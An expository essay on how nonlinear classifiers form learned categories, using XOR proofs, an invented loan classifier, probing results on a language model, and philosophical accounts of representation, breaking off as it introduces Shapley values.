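# Learned categories in nonlinear classifiers: what they are, how to find them, and what to call them

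## What a linear rule cannot express

A classifier is a procedure that uses a description of a case to assign it to a class, such as "spam" or "not spam" for a message, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. In machine learning, a programmer fixes the general form of the procedure but leaves many numbers open, and a training algorithm adjusts those numbers until the outputs agree well enough with a set of examples already labelled with the right answers. The trained model may treat certain groups of inputs alike on the way to its decision, although no one defined those groups. These groups are learned categories. People who find one usually want to name it, and the first names that come to mind are often psychological, such as "unreliable" for a group of borrowers or "deceptive" for a group of texts.

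The simplest classifiers have no such intermediate groupings. They multiply each input by a fixed weight and add the results. Their limits have been proved, and one that appears with only two inputs shows why a more complex model might have to sort its inputs into groups before producing an output.

### Weights, a threshold and the XOR proof

Suppose that a case comes as a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the inputs. A linear rule multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, adds the products and compares the total with another fixed number, the threshold t:

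w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

The output is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, trace this rule to the threshold units that McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943 as models of nerve cells, and to Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, which built on that idea. With two inputs, each case is a point on a plane, and the rule draws a straight line with class 1 on one side and class 0 on the other. With more inputs, the line becomes a flat surface. Classes that such a line or surface can divide are called linearly separable.

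Quite a lot is linearly separable. Let a and b be two conditions, each coded 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. "Both hold" (AND) is the rule a + b > 1.5, and "at least one holds" (OR) is the rule a + b > 0.5. Now take XOR, the exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of the two conditions holds. A linear rule for XOR would need two weights and a threshold that satisfy four inequalities:

- neither holds, output 0: 0 ≤ t
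- only a holds, output 1: w₁ > t
- only b holds, output 1: w₂ > t
- both hold, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the first line to the last gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t. Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. No numbers satisfy both, so no linear rule computes XOR. Cruciani (2022), in *On the capacity of neural networks*, gives the same proof with the inputs coded −1 and +1, where the threshold would have to be both above and below zero. The argument holds for any method of finding the weights. The course notes *Neural Networks* warn students of this situation, in which the training algorithm works correctly and the code contains no errors, but the model cannot represent what the task requires.

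Two yes/no inputs allow sixteen possible classes, and *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, counts fourteen of them as linearly separable, all but XOR and its complement. A formula in Cruciani's thesis gives the same count. A flat surface through the origin can split p points in N dimensions in 2 × [C(p−1, 0) + … + C(p−1, N−1)] ways, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. Treating the threshold as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1 makes p = 4 and N = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. With three yes/no inputs, it gives 128 out of 256 possible classes. This is an upper bound, because the formula assumes points in general position, whereas four corners of a cube lie on each face. The true count is lower, so a linear rule cannot express most of the classes on three inputs.

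The result is historically important because of *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), a mathematical study of what perceptrons can compute. One of the book's main examples was parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on, and XOR is parity with two inputs. The course chapter *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis* distinguishes their proof that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR from the broader claim many readers thought they had proved, that neural networks cannot compute it. *The XOR Problem* credits the proof with ending perceptron research and bringing on the first "AI winter", a long period of scarce funding. A second layer removes the obstacle, but according to *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, the field lacked an efficient way to train one in 1969.

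### A loan classifier with a hidden layer

A small invented classifier shows how the second layer does it. It decides on loan applications from three inputs, each 0 or 1:

- a: the applicant has recently changed address
- b: the applicant has recently changed employer
- y: the applicant has a steady income

Between the inputs and the decision stand two hidden units. A hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed function that is not a straight line. The function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The number that a unit takes on for a given input is its activation, and a row of such units is a hidden layer. The two units are

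h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

From them the classifier forms the value c = h1 − 2·h2, and then the score s = 2 − 3c + 2y. It approves the loan when s is above 0. The value c is only a convenient name for a combination of activations; written out, the score is 2 − 3·h1 + 6·h2 + 2y. There are eight possible applicants:

| a | b | y | h1 | h2 | c | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
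| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | approve |

The column c is the XOR of a and b, so it equals 1 when exactly one of them holds. Ana, an applicant, has changed address, has kept her employer and has no steady income, so a = 1, b = 0 and y = 0. Her activations are h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, her category value is 1, and her score is −1, so she is refused.

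The ReLUs change values in only two cells of this table, and those changes make the classifier nonlinear. The sum a + b is never negative, so the ReLU in h1 changes nothing. The ReLU in h2 replaces −1 with 0 in the two rows where a and b are both 0. Without this replacement, c would be (a + b) − 2(a + b − 1) = 2 − a − b, an ordinary weighted sum, and the whole classifier would be a linear rule. Any stack of purely linear layers also reduces to a linear rule, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe how the hidden layer maps the inputs into a new space in which the classes become linearly separable. They also report that, for a continuous fixed function, a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy if and only if the fixed function is not a polynomial.

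A model that can represent a function may not learn it in training. Yang (2025) makes this distinction when stating the theorem in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, writing that one hidden layer is enough "to represent (not learn)" such an approximation. The loan classifier illustrates only representation, since its weights were calculated by hand. It stands in for a trained model because readers can check every step.

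No linear rule over a, b and y reproduces all eight decisions. Such a rule would have to be right for the four applicants with y = 0, and so separate "exactly one change" from the rest, which is impossible under the four inequalities. The loan classifier is therefore a nonlinear classifier, meaning a model whose decision no single linear rule over its inputs can in general reproduce. A linear rule can still come close. The rule "approve if 2y − a − b > −0.5" matches the table in seven of the eight cases and is wrong only for the applicant who has changed both address and employer and has no steady income. The rule "approve if y − a + b > −0.5" also gets seven right. It correctly refuses Ana but wrongly approves the applicant without a steady income who has changed only employer. The two rules are equally accurate, but neither contains the category "exactly one change", on which the original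 decision depends.

A linear rule gives an input the same weight in every case, while a nonlinear rule can give it more influence in some cases than in others. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, illustrate this with measurements of iris flowers. A linear classifier separates one species from two others by sepal width in every case, while a nonlinear one relies on different combinations of sepal width and length from flower to flower. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, found similar variation in a classifier for points in a plane, where one class filled a triangle. Near the long side and the corners, both coordinates affected the answer, and along each of the other two sides it depended almost entirely on one coordinate. In the loan table,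 a change of address makes no difference to the decision on anyone with a steady income. For applicants without a steady income, it turns approval into refusal if they have kept the same employer, and refusal into approval if they have not.

### Curves, interactions and inseparable classes

The word "nonlinear" covers several properties that can occur separately. One is a curved effect of a single input. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with incomes between 20,000 and 60,000. This rule depends only on income, but no single threshold can express it, because approval starts at 20,000 and stops at 60,000.

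*Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) defines an interaction as a failure of separate effects to add up. Its baseline is the additive model, in which the expected outcome is a₁(x₁) + a₂(x₂), with one function for each input. These functions can have any shape, so the lender's income band could enter the sum without any interaction. When an input takes only the values 0 and 1, its function is always linear, because a straight line passes through any two points. Any nonlinearity in the loan classifier, as a function of the binary inputs a, b and y, is therefore interaction.

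For two yes/no conditions there is a standard measure. Write p₁₁ for the outcome when both hold, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the outcome when only one or only the other holds, and p₀₀ for the outcome when neither does. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), written mainly from the literature of epidemiology, takes the joint effect, subtracts the two separate effects and arrives at p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. Zero means that the effects add. Applied to simple logical classes it gives the following:

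| Class | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Interaction | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a > 0.5 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | a + b > 1.5 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | a + b > 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | none |

AND involves an interaction by any reasonable definition, because its value is the product ab, which cannot be written as a function of a plus a function of b. A linear rule can still express AND by adding a and b and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. The total is additive, but the threshold treats totals of 0 and 1 the same. So finding an interaction in a classifier's decisions is not enough to show that the classifier has learned a category that no linear rule can express.

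In XOR, unlike AND, the effect of one input reverses when the other input changes. In a linear rule, switching a from 0 to 1 adds w₁ to the total whatever b is. If w₁ is positive, the switch can change the output from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. XOR requires the first change when b is 0 and the second when b is 1. Statisticians call this reversal a crossover or qualitative interaction. Berrington de González and Cox cite an example from a British cohort study of a type of hormone replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Among women of normal weight, those who had ever used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of those who had not. Among obese women the ratio was 0.67, so no single weight for "has used the therapy" fits both groups.

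A linear rule cannot express a class with a reversal, and it cannot express some classes without one either. An example with four conditions is the class "x₁ and x₂ both hold, or x₃ and x₄ both hold", where switching a condition on can only help. A linear rule would need w₁ + w₂ > t and w₃ + w₄ > t because those pairs qualify, and w₁ + w₃ ≤ t and w₂ + w₄ ≤ t because those pairs do not. Adding the first two inequalities puts the sum of all four weights above 2t, while adding the last two puts it at or below 2t, which is the same contradiction as in XOR.

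### The scale of the output

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used for the outcome, even when the facts are the same. If a risk is 1% with neither factor present, 2% with either one alone and 4% with both, the interaction in percentages is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 percentage point. The base-2 logarithms of those percentages are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the interaction on the logarithmic scale is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. It is zero because each factor doubles the risk, and doublings add up on a logarithmic scale.

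In real data, an interaction can even be positive on one scale and negative on another. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives figures on lung cancer among people with and without exposure to asbestos. The risk was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers with it, 0.95% for smokers without it and 4.50% for smokers with it. Measured in differences, the interaction is plus 2.99 percentage points, so the two exposures together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. Measured in ratios, it is 0.78, where 1 would mean no interaction, so together they multiply the risk by less than the product of their separate effects. The tutorial also shows that if both factors affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of these two scales. Reporting an interaction without naming the scale therefore tells the reader very little. The choice of scale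 should depend on the use. A health service with a hundred doses to give out needs differences, because they show how many more people the doses would cure in each group.

Some interactions remain under every one-to-one rescaling of the outcomes. One example is a reversal, because no such rescaling can make an effect that runs in opposite directions run the same way throughout. Another is the pattern in AND, where a has no effect when b is 0 and some effect when b is 1, which the tutorial calls a "pure" interaction. A linear rule can still express AND, because a threshold merges outcomes that a one-to-one rescaling must keep apart.

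The loan classifier has two obvious scales, the score and the decision, and the interaction between two inputs depends on which one we use. The category value c and steady income y do not interact on the score, since s = 2 − 3c + 2y is a plain sum. On the decision, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0, their interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, because steady income gets applicants with c = 1 approved and makes no difference to those who would be approved anyway. Among applicants with a steady income, the interaction between a and b is 4 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 6 on the score but 0 on the decision, since all four combinations of a and b are approved. Someone who saw only the decisions on these applicants would have no sign that the classifier used XOR. Numerical interaction scores for larger models also depend on the scale.

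### The coding of the inputs

Whether a rule is linear depends as much on how the inputs are described as on the units of the output. Suppose the application form replaced its separate questions about address and employer with a single question about whether the answers to those two are the same or different. Call the new input d, with d = 1 for "different". Then d equals c for every applicant, the score is 2 − 3d + 2y, and the loan classifier is a linear rule over d and y that makes the same decisions as before.

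Or suppose that the form records only the number of recent changes, n, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The category is then "n equals 1". It depends on a single input, so there can be no interaction between inputs, only a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A linear rule over n still fails, because the one value that belongs to the category lies between two that do not. The same decisions about the same eight people therefore show an interaction under one coding, a curved effect under another and a linear rule under a third. Berrington de González and Cox make a related point about experiments in which two inputs serve as coordinates. They suggest that other coordinates may be easier to interpret, and that it may be best not to divide the results into separate effects and interactions.

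Changing the unit, rather than the inputs, can also overcome the difficulty. Cruciani discusses a unit that squares its weighted sum before comparing it with the threshold. With weights 1 and −1, the square is (a − b)², which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they agree, so a single such unit can compute XOR. The blog post *Animated Logical Graphs • 81* (2021) attributes the trouble with XOR to the choice of threshold devices as models of the neuron, and compares that choice to doing mathematics with inequalities but no equations.

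Each coding of the inputs makes some classes easy for a linear rule and others hard, and logic alone does not favour either coding. XOR is easy when d is an input, but this does not show that XOR is inherently simple or that the original form had the wrong questions. Suppose the inputs are a and d, and the rule must pick out the applicants who have changed employer, those with b = 1. Since d = 1 exactly when a and b differ, b = 1 exactly when a and d differ. The class that b alone identified on the original form is now the XOR of the two inputs, so no linear rule over a and d can pick it out.

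"Nonlinear" is therefore short for "nonlinear in these inputs". The term is still meaningful because a given system receives its inputs in only one coding, and we can prove what a linear rule can do with that coding. The loan classifier receives a and b but not d, so it has to compute the equivalent of d from h1 and h2. The last step, from c and y to the score, is then a linear rule. Large networks repeat this process over many layers, and a category that no linear rule finds in the inputs may become linear in a later layer.

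## What counts as a learned category

The invented loan classifier computes a value c that is 1 for applicants with exactly one recent change and 0 for everyone else. This group counts as a learned category under some of the definitions in use but not others. It seems natural to call it one, but it differs from the set of applicants the classifier refuses, and no single hidden unit identifies it.

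### Four definitions

A category's extension is the set of inputs that fall in it, as opposed to its name. The extension of "exactly one change" is four of the eight possible applicants: those who have changed only their address or only their employer, with or without a steady income. Under a good definition, this group should count as a learned category in the loan classifier but not in a model that lacks the category.

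The simplest definition counts any set of inputs with the same output as a category. In the loan classifier this gives two groups, the two applicants it refuses and the six it approves. The applicants with exactly one change end up on both sides, because a steady income gets two of the four approved. Outputs also leave open how a model arrives at them. Consider a second invented classifier with the hidden units

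g1 = ReLU(a − b − y)

g2 = ReLU(b − a − y)

which refuses the loan when g1 + g2 is above 0. The unit g1 is 1 only for applicants without a steady income who have changed address alone, and g2 is 1 only for those without a steady income who have changed employer alone. All eight decisions match those of the original classifier. Yet an applicant with one change and a steady income sets both units to 0, exactly as an applicant with no changes does, so nothing after this hidden layer could pick out "exactly one change". The two classifiers agree on every output and only one of them contains the category.

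Another definition groups inputs that produce similar activations inside the model. In the original classifier, the pair (h1, h2) is (0, 0) for no changes, (1, 0) for one and (2, 1) for both. Clustering these activations into three groups will produce "exactly one change" as one of them. Clustering them into two will probably join the nearest points, (0, 0) and (1, 0). The classifier's next step instead gives the same value of c to (0, 0) and (2, 1), the two points furthest apart. Distances between activations also depend on details that don't affect the output. Multiplying h2 by 10 and dividing its weight in the score by 10 leaves every score unchanged, but increases the distance between applicants with one change and those with both from about 1.4 to about 10.

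López-Rubio's *Throwing light on black boxes* instead defines a unit's category as the set of images for which the unit's activation exceeds a chosen threshold. In the loan classifier, h1 > 0.5 gives the applicants with at least one change and h2 > 0.5 gives those with both, but no threshold on either unit gives "exactly one change". To include that category, the definition has to allow features that combine several units, as c does, but this makes it too broad. For example, the sum 1 − h1 + h2 is 1 for applicants with no changes and 0 for everyone else. An observer can therefore use the hidden layer to identify applicants with no changes, although the score never separates them from applicants with both changes and the same income status.

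Under the remaining definition, a learned category is a grouping that a trained model forms and then uses, so that later computation treats its members alike and differently from other inputs. In the loan classifier, h1 and h2 enter the score only through −3·h1 + 6·h2, which equals −3c. Every applicant with exactly one change therefore loses 3 points, whichever change it was, and nobody else loses any. This definition counts "exactly one change" as a learned category but not "no changes". It is also the definition that matters for explaining decisions, because a grouping the model doesn't use can't have affected any of them.

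A category is active when the input belongs to it. It is also decisive if the output would have been different without it. For an applicant with one change and a steady income, the category is active but not decisive, because it lowers the score from 4 to 1 and the applicant gets the loan either way. For Ana, who has no steady income, it is both, because it lowers her score from 2 to −1 and she is refused the loan.

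The use definition allows more than one list of categories. The score adds 6 when h2 is 1, so "both changes" is also a learned category, one step earlier in the computation. Fixing h2 at 0 would take 6 points from everyone with both changes, and they would all be refused. We need c to find which applicants the whole classifier treats alike and h2 to find what a fault in one unit would do. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend this view for networks in general in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and they would judge a proposed division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

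### Labels, inputs, clusters and concepts

A training label is an answer, such as "defaulted" or "repaid", that someone attached to an example before training. A model can form categories that no label mentions. López-Rubio discusses networks trained on photographs labelled as dining rooms, kitchens and other scenes, in which some units came to respond to chairs or tables. A model can also predict a label correctly without forming the category that the label names. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions that a network might tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

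A model receives its inputs ready-made, so they are not learned categories. The loan classifier uses steady income in its score but did not learn that category. On the recoded form, where the single input d replaces a and b, "exactly one change" would be an input too.

A statistical cluster is a grouping in the data that exists whether or not anyone trains a model on it. For example, most people who change employer might also move house, so the lender's records would form one cluster of applicants who did both and another of applicants who did neither. The loan classifier does not distinguish these clusters, because it gives both the same value of c.

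Freiesleben defines a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts changes over time, and "smartphone" was not one of them a hundred years ago. López-Rubio distinguishes a category, which is a set of images, from a concept, which is a body of knowledge that people use to classify things, and holds that only a human can match one with the other. A network may therefore have a category that contains a definite set of images but for which nobody has a concept.

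### Coactivation, function and error

Freiesleben gives concepts two roles. They sort things into those the concept applies to and those it does not, and they enable whoever has them to do certain tasks. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. He turns these roles into two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. First, the part must coactivate with the concept, meaning that it becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept. Second, removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's effect on the model's predictions. The value c meets both conditions for the concept "exactly one change". It is 1 for applicants with exactly one change and for no others, and fixing it at 0 would get Ana approved.

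Freiesleben applies these conditions to the popular claim that single units of image classifiers stand for human concepts. Much of the support for this claim comes from network dissection, a method that compares the part of an image that activates a unit with the part that people have marked as, say, a wheel. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by their combined area. The best examples scored only about 30%, and any score of at least 4% counted as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When the method's developers later removed units, performance on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that the evidence for concepts in single units is very weak on both conditions.

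López-Rubio interprets the same redundancy more favourably. If many units learn slightly different versions of a category, a typical example will activate nearly all of them and a borderline one only some, as expected of a category with fuzzy edges. Small losses from removing one unit at a time do not count against this view, because the other units could compensate. Removing all 37 units together would be a better test. Freiesleben expects that this too would do little damage, but he cites no experiment that tested it.

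Philosophers who write about representation set similar conditions and add one about error. Harding proposed three criteria in 2023, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies to a network's activations. The activations must carry information about some property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

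A network's activations often contain information that the network doesn't use. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a successful probe may be picking up information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that probing's reliance on information rather than use is a general problem, which interventions sometimes help to overcome.

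The condition about error is included because a state that can never be false does not seem to be a claim about anything. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske used "carrying information" in a sense that implies truth, so nothing can carry the information that there is a fire when there is none. A theory that equated representing with carrying information in this sense would leave no room for false representations. *Representation in large language models* nevertheless drops the requirement. Defenders of the requirement want representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper replies that neither explains anything by itself, so the possibility of error need not be part of the test.

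In the loan classifier, c can never be wrong if it stands for the answers on the form, because it equals the XOR of a and b on every possible form. If it stands for what happened in the applicant's life, it is wrong whenever somebody ticks the wrong box. The weights are the same in both cases, so they don't determine what c stands for.

### Content from history and surroundings

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that researchers look in the wrong place when they search a network's computations for its content. They favour externalism, the view that what a word or state is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker or system. They compare content to the value of money. A chemist could not explain a banknote's value by analysing its atoms, because that value comes from how people treat the note.

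Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates a mortgage applicant as high risk. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names, in which someone names a thing and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones, intending to refer to the same thing. SmartCredit has no intentions and never named anything, so Cappelen and Dever look for a more abstract counterpart to this process and find it in training. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk", score the network's outputs against those labels and adjust its weights accordingly. On this account, the output is about high risk because the training compared it with that property.

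Labeling mistakes can make it unclear what a classifier's output means. Suppose that Pat, a programmer, labels the training cases and mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The property that all the marked cases share is then "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If the shared property determines the content of SmartCredit's output, the output means this disjunction. If Pat's intention determines it, the output means "high risk". Cappelen and Dever would choose the rule whose interpretation gives the system's users the most knowledge.

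Cappelen and Dever also consider the objection that users do not need a network's outputs to have content. A bank could treat an output as evidence of risk, as people treat smoke as evidence of fire, without supposing that the network means anything by it. They reply with the example of a network that detects stop signs. They argue that its training shows only that it responds to some complicated property S, which most of the positive training images have and most of the negative ones lack. Small alterations to an image, some of them invisible to people, can make such networks fail, so an image can have S without showing a stop sign, or the reverse. Users who want to rely on the network as evidence would need a theory of when S and stop signs go together, and Cappelen and Dever suspect that such a theory would come close to a theory of content.

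This answers the objection but makes externalism less useful for prediction. To predict what the detector will do with an altered sign, we have to know S, and a training history that fixes the content as "stop sign" does not reveal S. The history may determine what an output means to the people who rely on it, but we still have to examine the network to find the extension of the category it learned. The account also covers only outputs, since Cappelen and Dever leave internal states for later work. Nobody labels applicants for "exactly one change", so the training provides no property to compare c with.

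### Readable XORs in a language model

In January 2024 Marks reported that a language model linearly represents XORs of seemingly unrelated features. "Linearly represents" here means only that a linear probe, a linear rule applied to the model's activations, can predict whether the XOR holds. Marks had expected the opposite and ran the experiment to refute a colleague's claim.

Marks took true and false statements about where cities are, such as that Calgary is in Canada, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks ran LLaMA-2-13B on the statements and recorded its activations in the fourteenth layer at the final full stop, then trained probes on the activations from 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. One probe had to detect whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both, which is the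 XOR of the two features. A probe can score 75% on this task by detecting OR, which agrees with XOR in three of the four combinations. Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect on this and every other XOR in the experiment.

It is hard to see what use a language model would have for that combination. If it kept track of the XORs of all its features, their number would grow exponentially, since N features have about 2ᴺ of them. Several explanations are available:

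- The XOR is an accident. The many layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions mix the features so thoroughly that some direction in the activations happens to match it. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights. "Alice" and "not" remained readable, but the probe for their XOR no longer beat 75%, which counts against pure accident.
- The XOR is a by-product of useful work. The model may compute many other features that depend on both conditions, and a probe can add up their faint signals. Marks found this the most likely explanation, without being satisfied with it. In a related version, the model computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, and the difference is regular enough for a probe to detect.
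- The model computes many combinations early on because some of them will be useful later. XORs with "not" are plausible candidates. A statement in this material is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, that the city is in the place named and that the sentence contains "not".

Readable XORs should make it harder for probes to generalize. Suppose researchers train a probe for condition a on examples in which b never holds. On those examples, a and "a XOR b" are identical, so the probe may pick up both, but they always disagree when b holds. If both signals were equally strong, the probe would do no better than chance on examples where b holds, but in practice probes often generalize fairly well. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, though one trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" also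 accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than either condition alone.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers a possible reason. Newgas trained a small network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair among 100 yes/no inputs, with three inputs on at a time. The weights from the inputs to each hidden unit settled near two values, one positive and one negative. For any two inputs, the hidden units therefore fall into four classes, according to which weight each input has. The right weighted sum of the four classes gives AND, and other weighted sums give any other logical function of the two inputs, with some error.

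In Newgas's simplified calculation, reading out a single input takes weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3 on the four classes, while XOR takes 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is about 6.8 for the input and 16.3 for XOR. Training methods usually penalise large weights, so a probe that could use either signal will tend to use the single input. Newgas notes that if the penalty is on the absolute sizes of the weights, the probe may favour XOR instead in some settings.

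This explains how XORs could be readable while probes still carry over to new cases, but the evidence comes from a toy model and does not fit well with the shuffling test. Newgas found similar readouts when the first layer kept random weights, which suggests that XORs can become readable without the model being trained to compute them. Neither result shows that a language model uses "Alice XOR not". Until someone shows that a later step depends on it, the XOR resembles "no changes" in the loan classifier, a grouping that an observer can read out but the model may never use.

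### Clever Hans classifiers

Models sometimes rely heavily on categories that have nothing to do with their task. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Lapuschkin and colleagues found classifiers that likewise reached correct answers using irrelevant cues.

One classifier used Fisher vectors, which summarise an image by statistics of its small patches, and was trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses in that collection about as well as a deep neural network did. The researchers made relevance maps for both, which divide the score for an image among its pixels. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag gave the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag,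 and nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score considerably but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

After noticing the tag in individual maps, the researchers developed a method that clusters the maps for a whole class and applied it to the horse images. It produced four clusters, centred on horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide pictures. The tag formed two clusters, so clusters of maps need not correspond one to one with categories. The researchers also used the method to find a fault in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected its maps by eye. The network accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane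 pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's outputs.

The source tag satisfies the conditions of information and use more clearly than any XOR in Marks's experiment. It predicts "horse" in the collection, and removing it changes the score. The Ferrari also shows why the condition about error is hard to apply. If the classifier's output means "horse", as Cappelen and Dever's account would suggest, the classifier made a mistake about the Ferrari. Judged only by what it responds to, it correctly detected a tag. The first description is accurate about the output as its users understand it, and the second is accurate about the category that produced it.

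### Disjunctive categories

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a category that is harder to describe than a source tag. In a common version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald that anyone examines before that date is also grue, so the examples alone cannot show whether a learner has acquired the category "green" or "grue".

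Gaps in training data create the same uncertainty, even when no dates are involved. Suppose a lender's records contain nobody who has changed both address and employer. "Exactly one change" and "at least one change" then agree on every record, so a model trained on the records might have learned either. How it classifies the first applicant with both changes would show which. Cappelen and Dever point out that two networks trained on the same data can classify new cases differently if the training has a random element, which suggests that they have learned different properties. Such a property may be too complicated to express in any human language.

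Even the choice of scoring function can favour a disjunction. Suppose SmartCredit gives a high-risk case a 0.01 probability of being high risk. Lowering this to 0.001 raises the penalty by less than 2% under the Brier score, but by 50% under log loss. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit makes many extreme errors of this kind about bitcoin speculators. The property that best fits its training might then be "high risk" under the Brier score, and "a bitcoin speculator, or a high-risk applicant who is not one" under log loss.

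A description containing "or" may refer to one category or to several that lead to the same result. "Exactly one change" means "address but not employer, or employer but not address". In the original loan classifier, both alternatives produce the activations (1, 0), so no later step could treat them differently, and they form one category. For applicants without a steady income, the second invented classifier has a separate unit for each alternative and combines them only in the final sum, so it is more accurately described as having two categories with the same effect on the decision. The word "or" in a description therefore reveals little about the model, especially since the same category can be described without "or" when d is an input.

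Categories without a name can also be reliable. Freiesleben describes textures that predict "sweater" well in new images although people do not use them to recognise sweaters. He speculates that, for prediction alone, the useful concepts people do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

A category that no linear rule can express can still be easy for people to learn. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested this in 1961 with eight figures that differed in three two-valued properties, such as shape, colour and size. Participants learned to sort the figures into two groups of four, which can be done in six essentially different ways. Sorting by one property was easiest, followed by XOR, for example black triangles and white squares against the rest, with size irrelevant. XOR has the same structure as "exactly one change" among the eight loan applicants, where income is irrelevant. Participants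 found it easier than a category that a linear rule can express, in which a figure belongs if it has at least two of three given values.

Medin and Schwanenflugel made the comparison more directly in 1981. They gave people pairs of sorting problems that were alike except that a linear rule could solve only one of each pair, and found no sign that the linearly solvable problem was easier to learn.

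## Finding the category from inputs and outputs

An auditor who can submit applications to the invented loan classifier, but cannot look inside it, can still learn everything about its decisions by trying all eight applicants. This soon becomes impractical with more inputs. Twenty yes/no inputs allow about a million cases, and a film review contains hundreds of words, each of which could be kept or removed. Most methods that work from outside therefore summarise how the output depends on the inputs. The most common summary gives each input one score, which works badly for a category like "exactly one change".

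### One score for each input

Suppose the output c is 1 for applicants with exactly one recent change and 0 for the rest, and the four combinations of a (changed address) and b (changed employer) are equally common. The best linear fit to c has the form k + m₁a + m₂b. Because a and b are independent here, m₁ is the average of c among applicants with a = 1 minus its average among those with a = 0. Both averages are 0.5, since each group has one combination with c = 1 and one with c = 0. So m₁ = 0, and m₂ = 0 for the same reason. The best fit is therefore the constant 0.5, and its zero coefficients would suggest that neither input matters, although a and b together determine c.

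The Shapley value is a more careful score. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members, and the popular method SHAP applies it to the inputs of a model. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are known. Reveal the inputs one at a time and record how much the output changes with each. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders:

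φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i.

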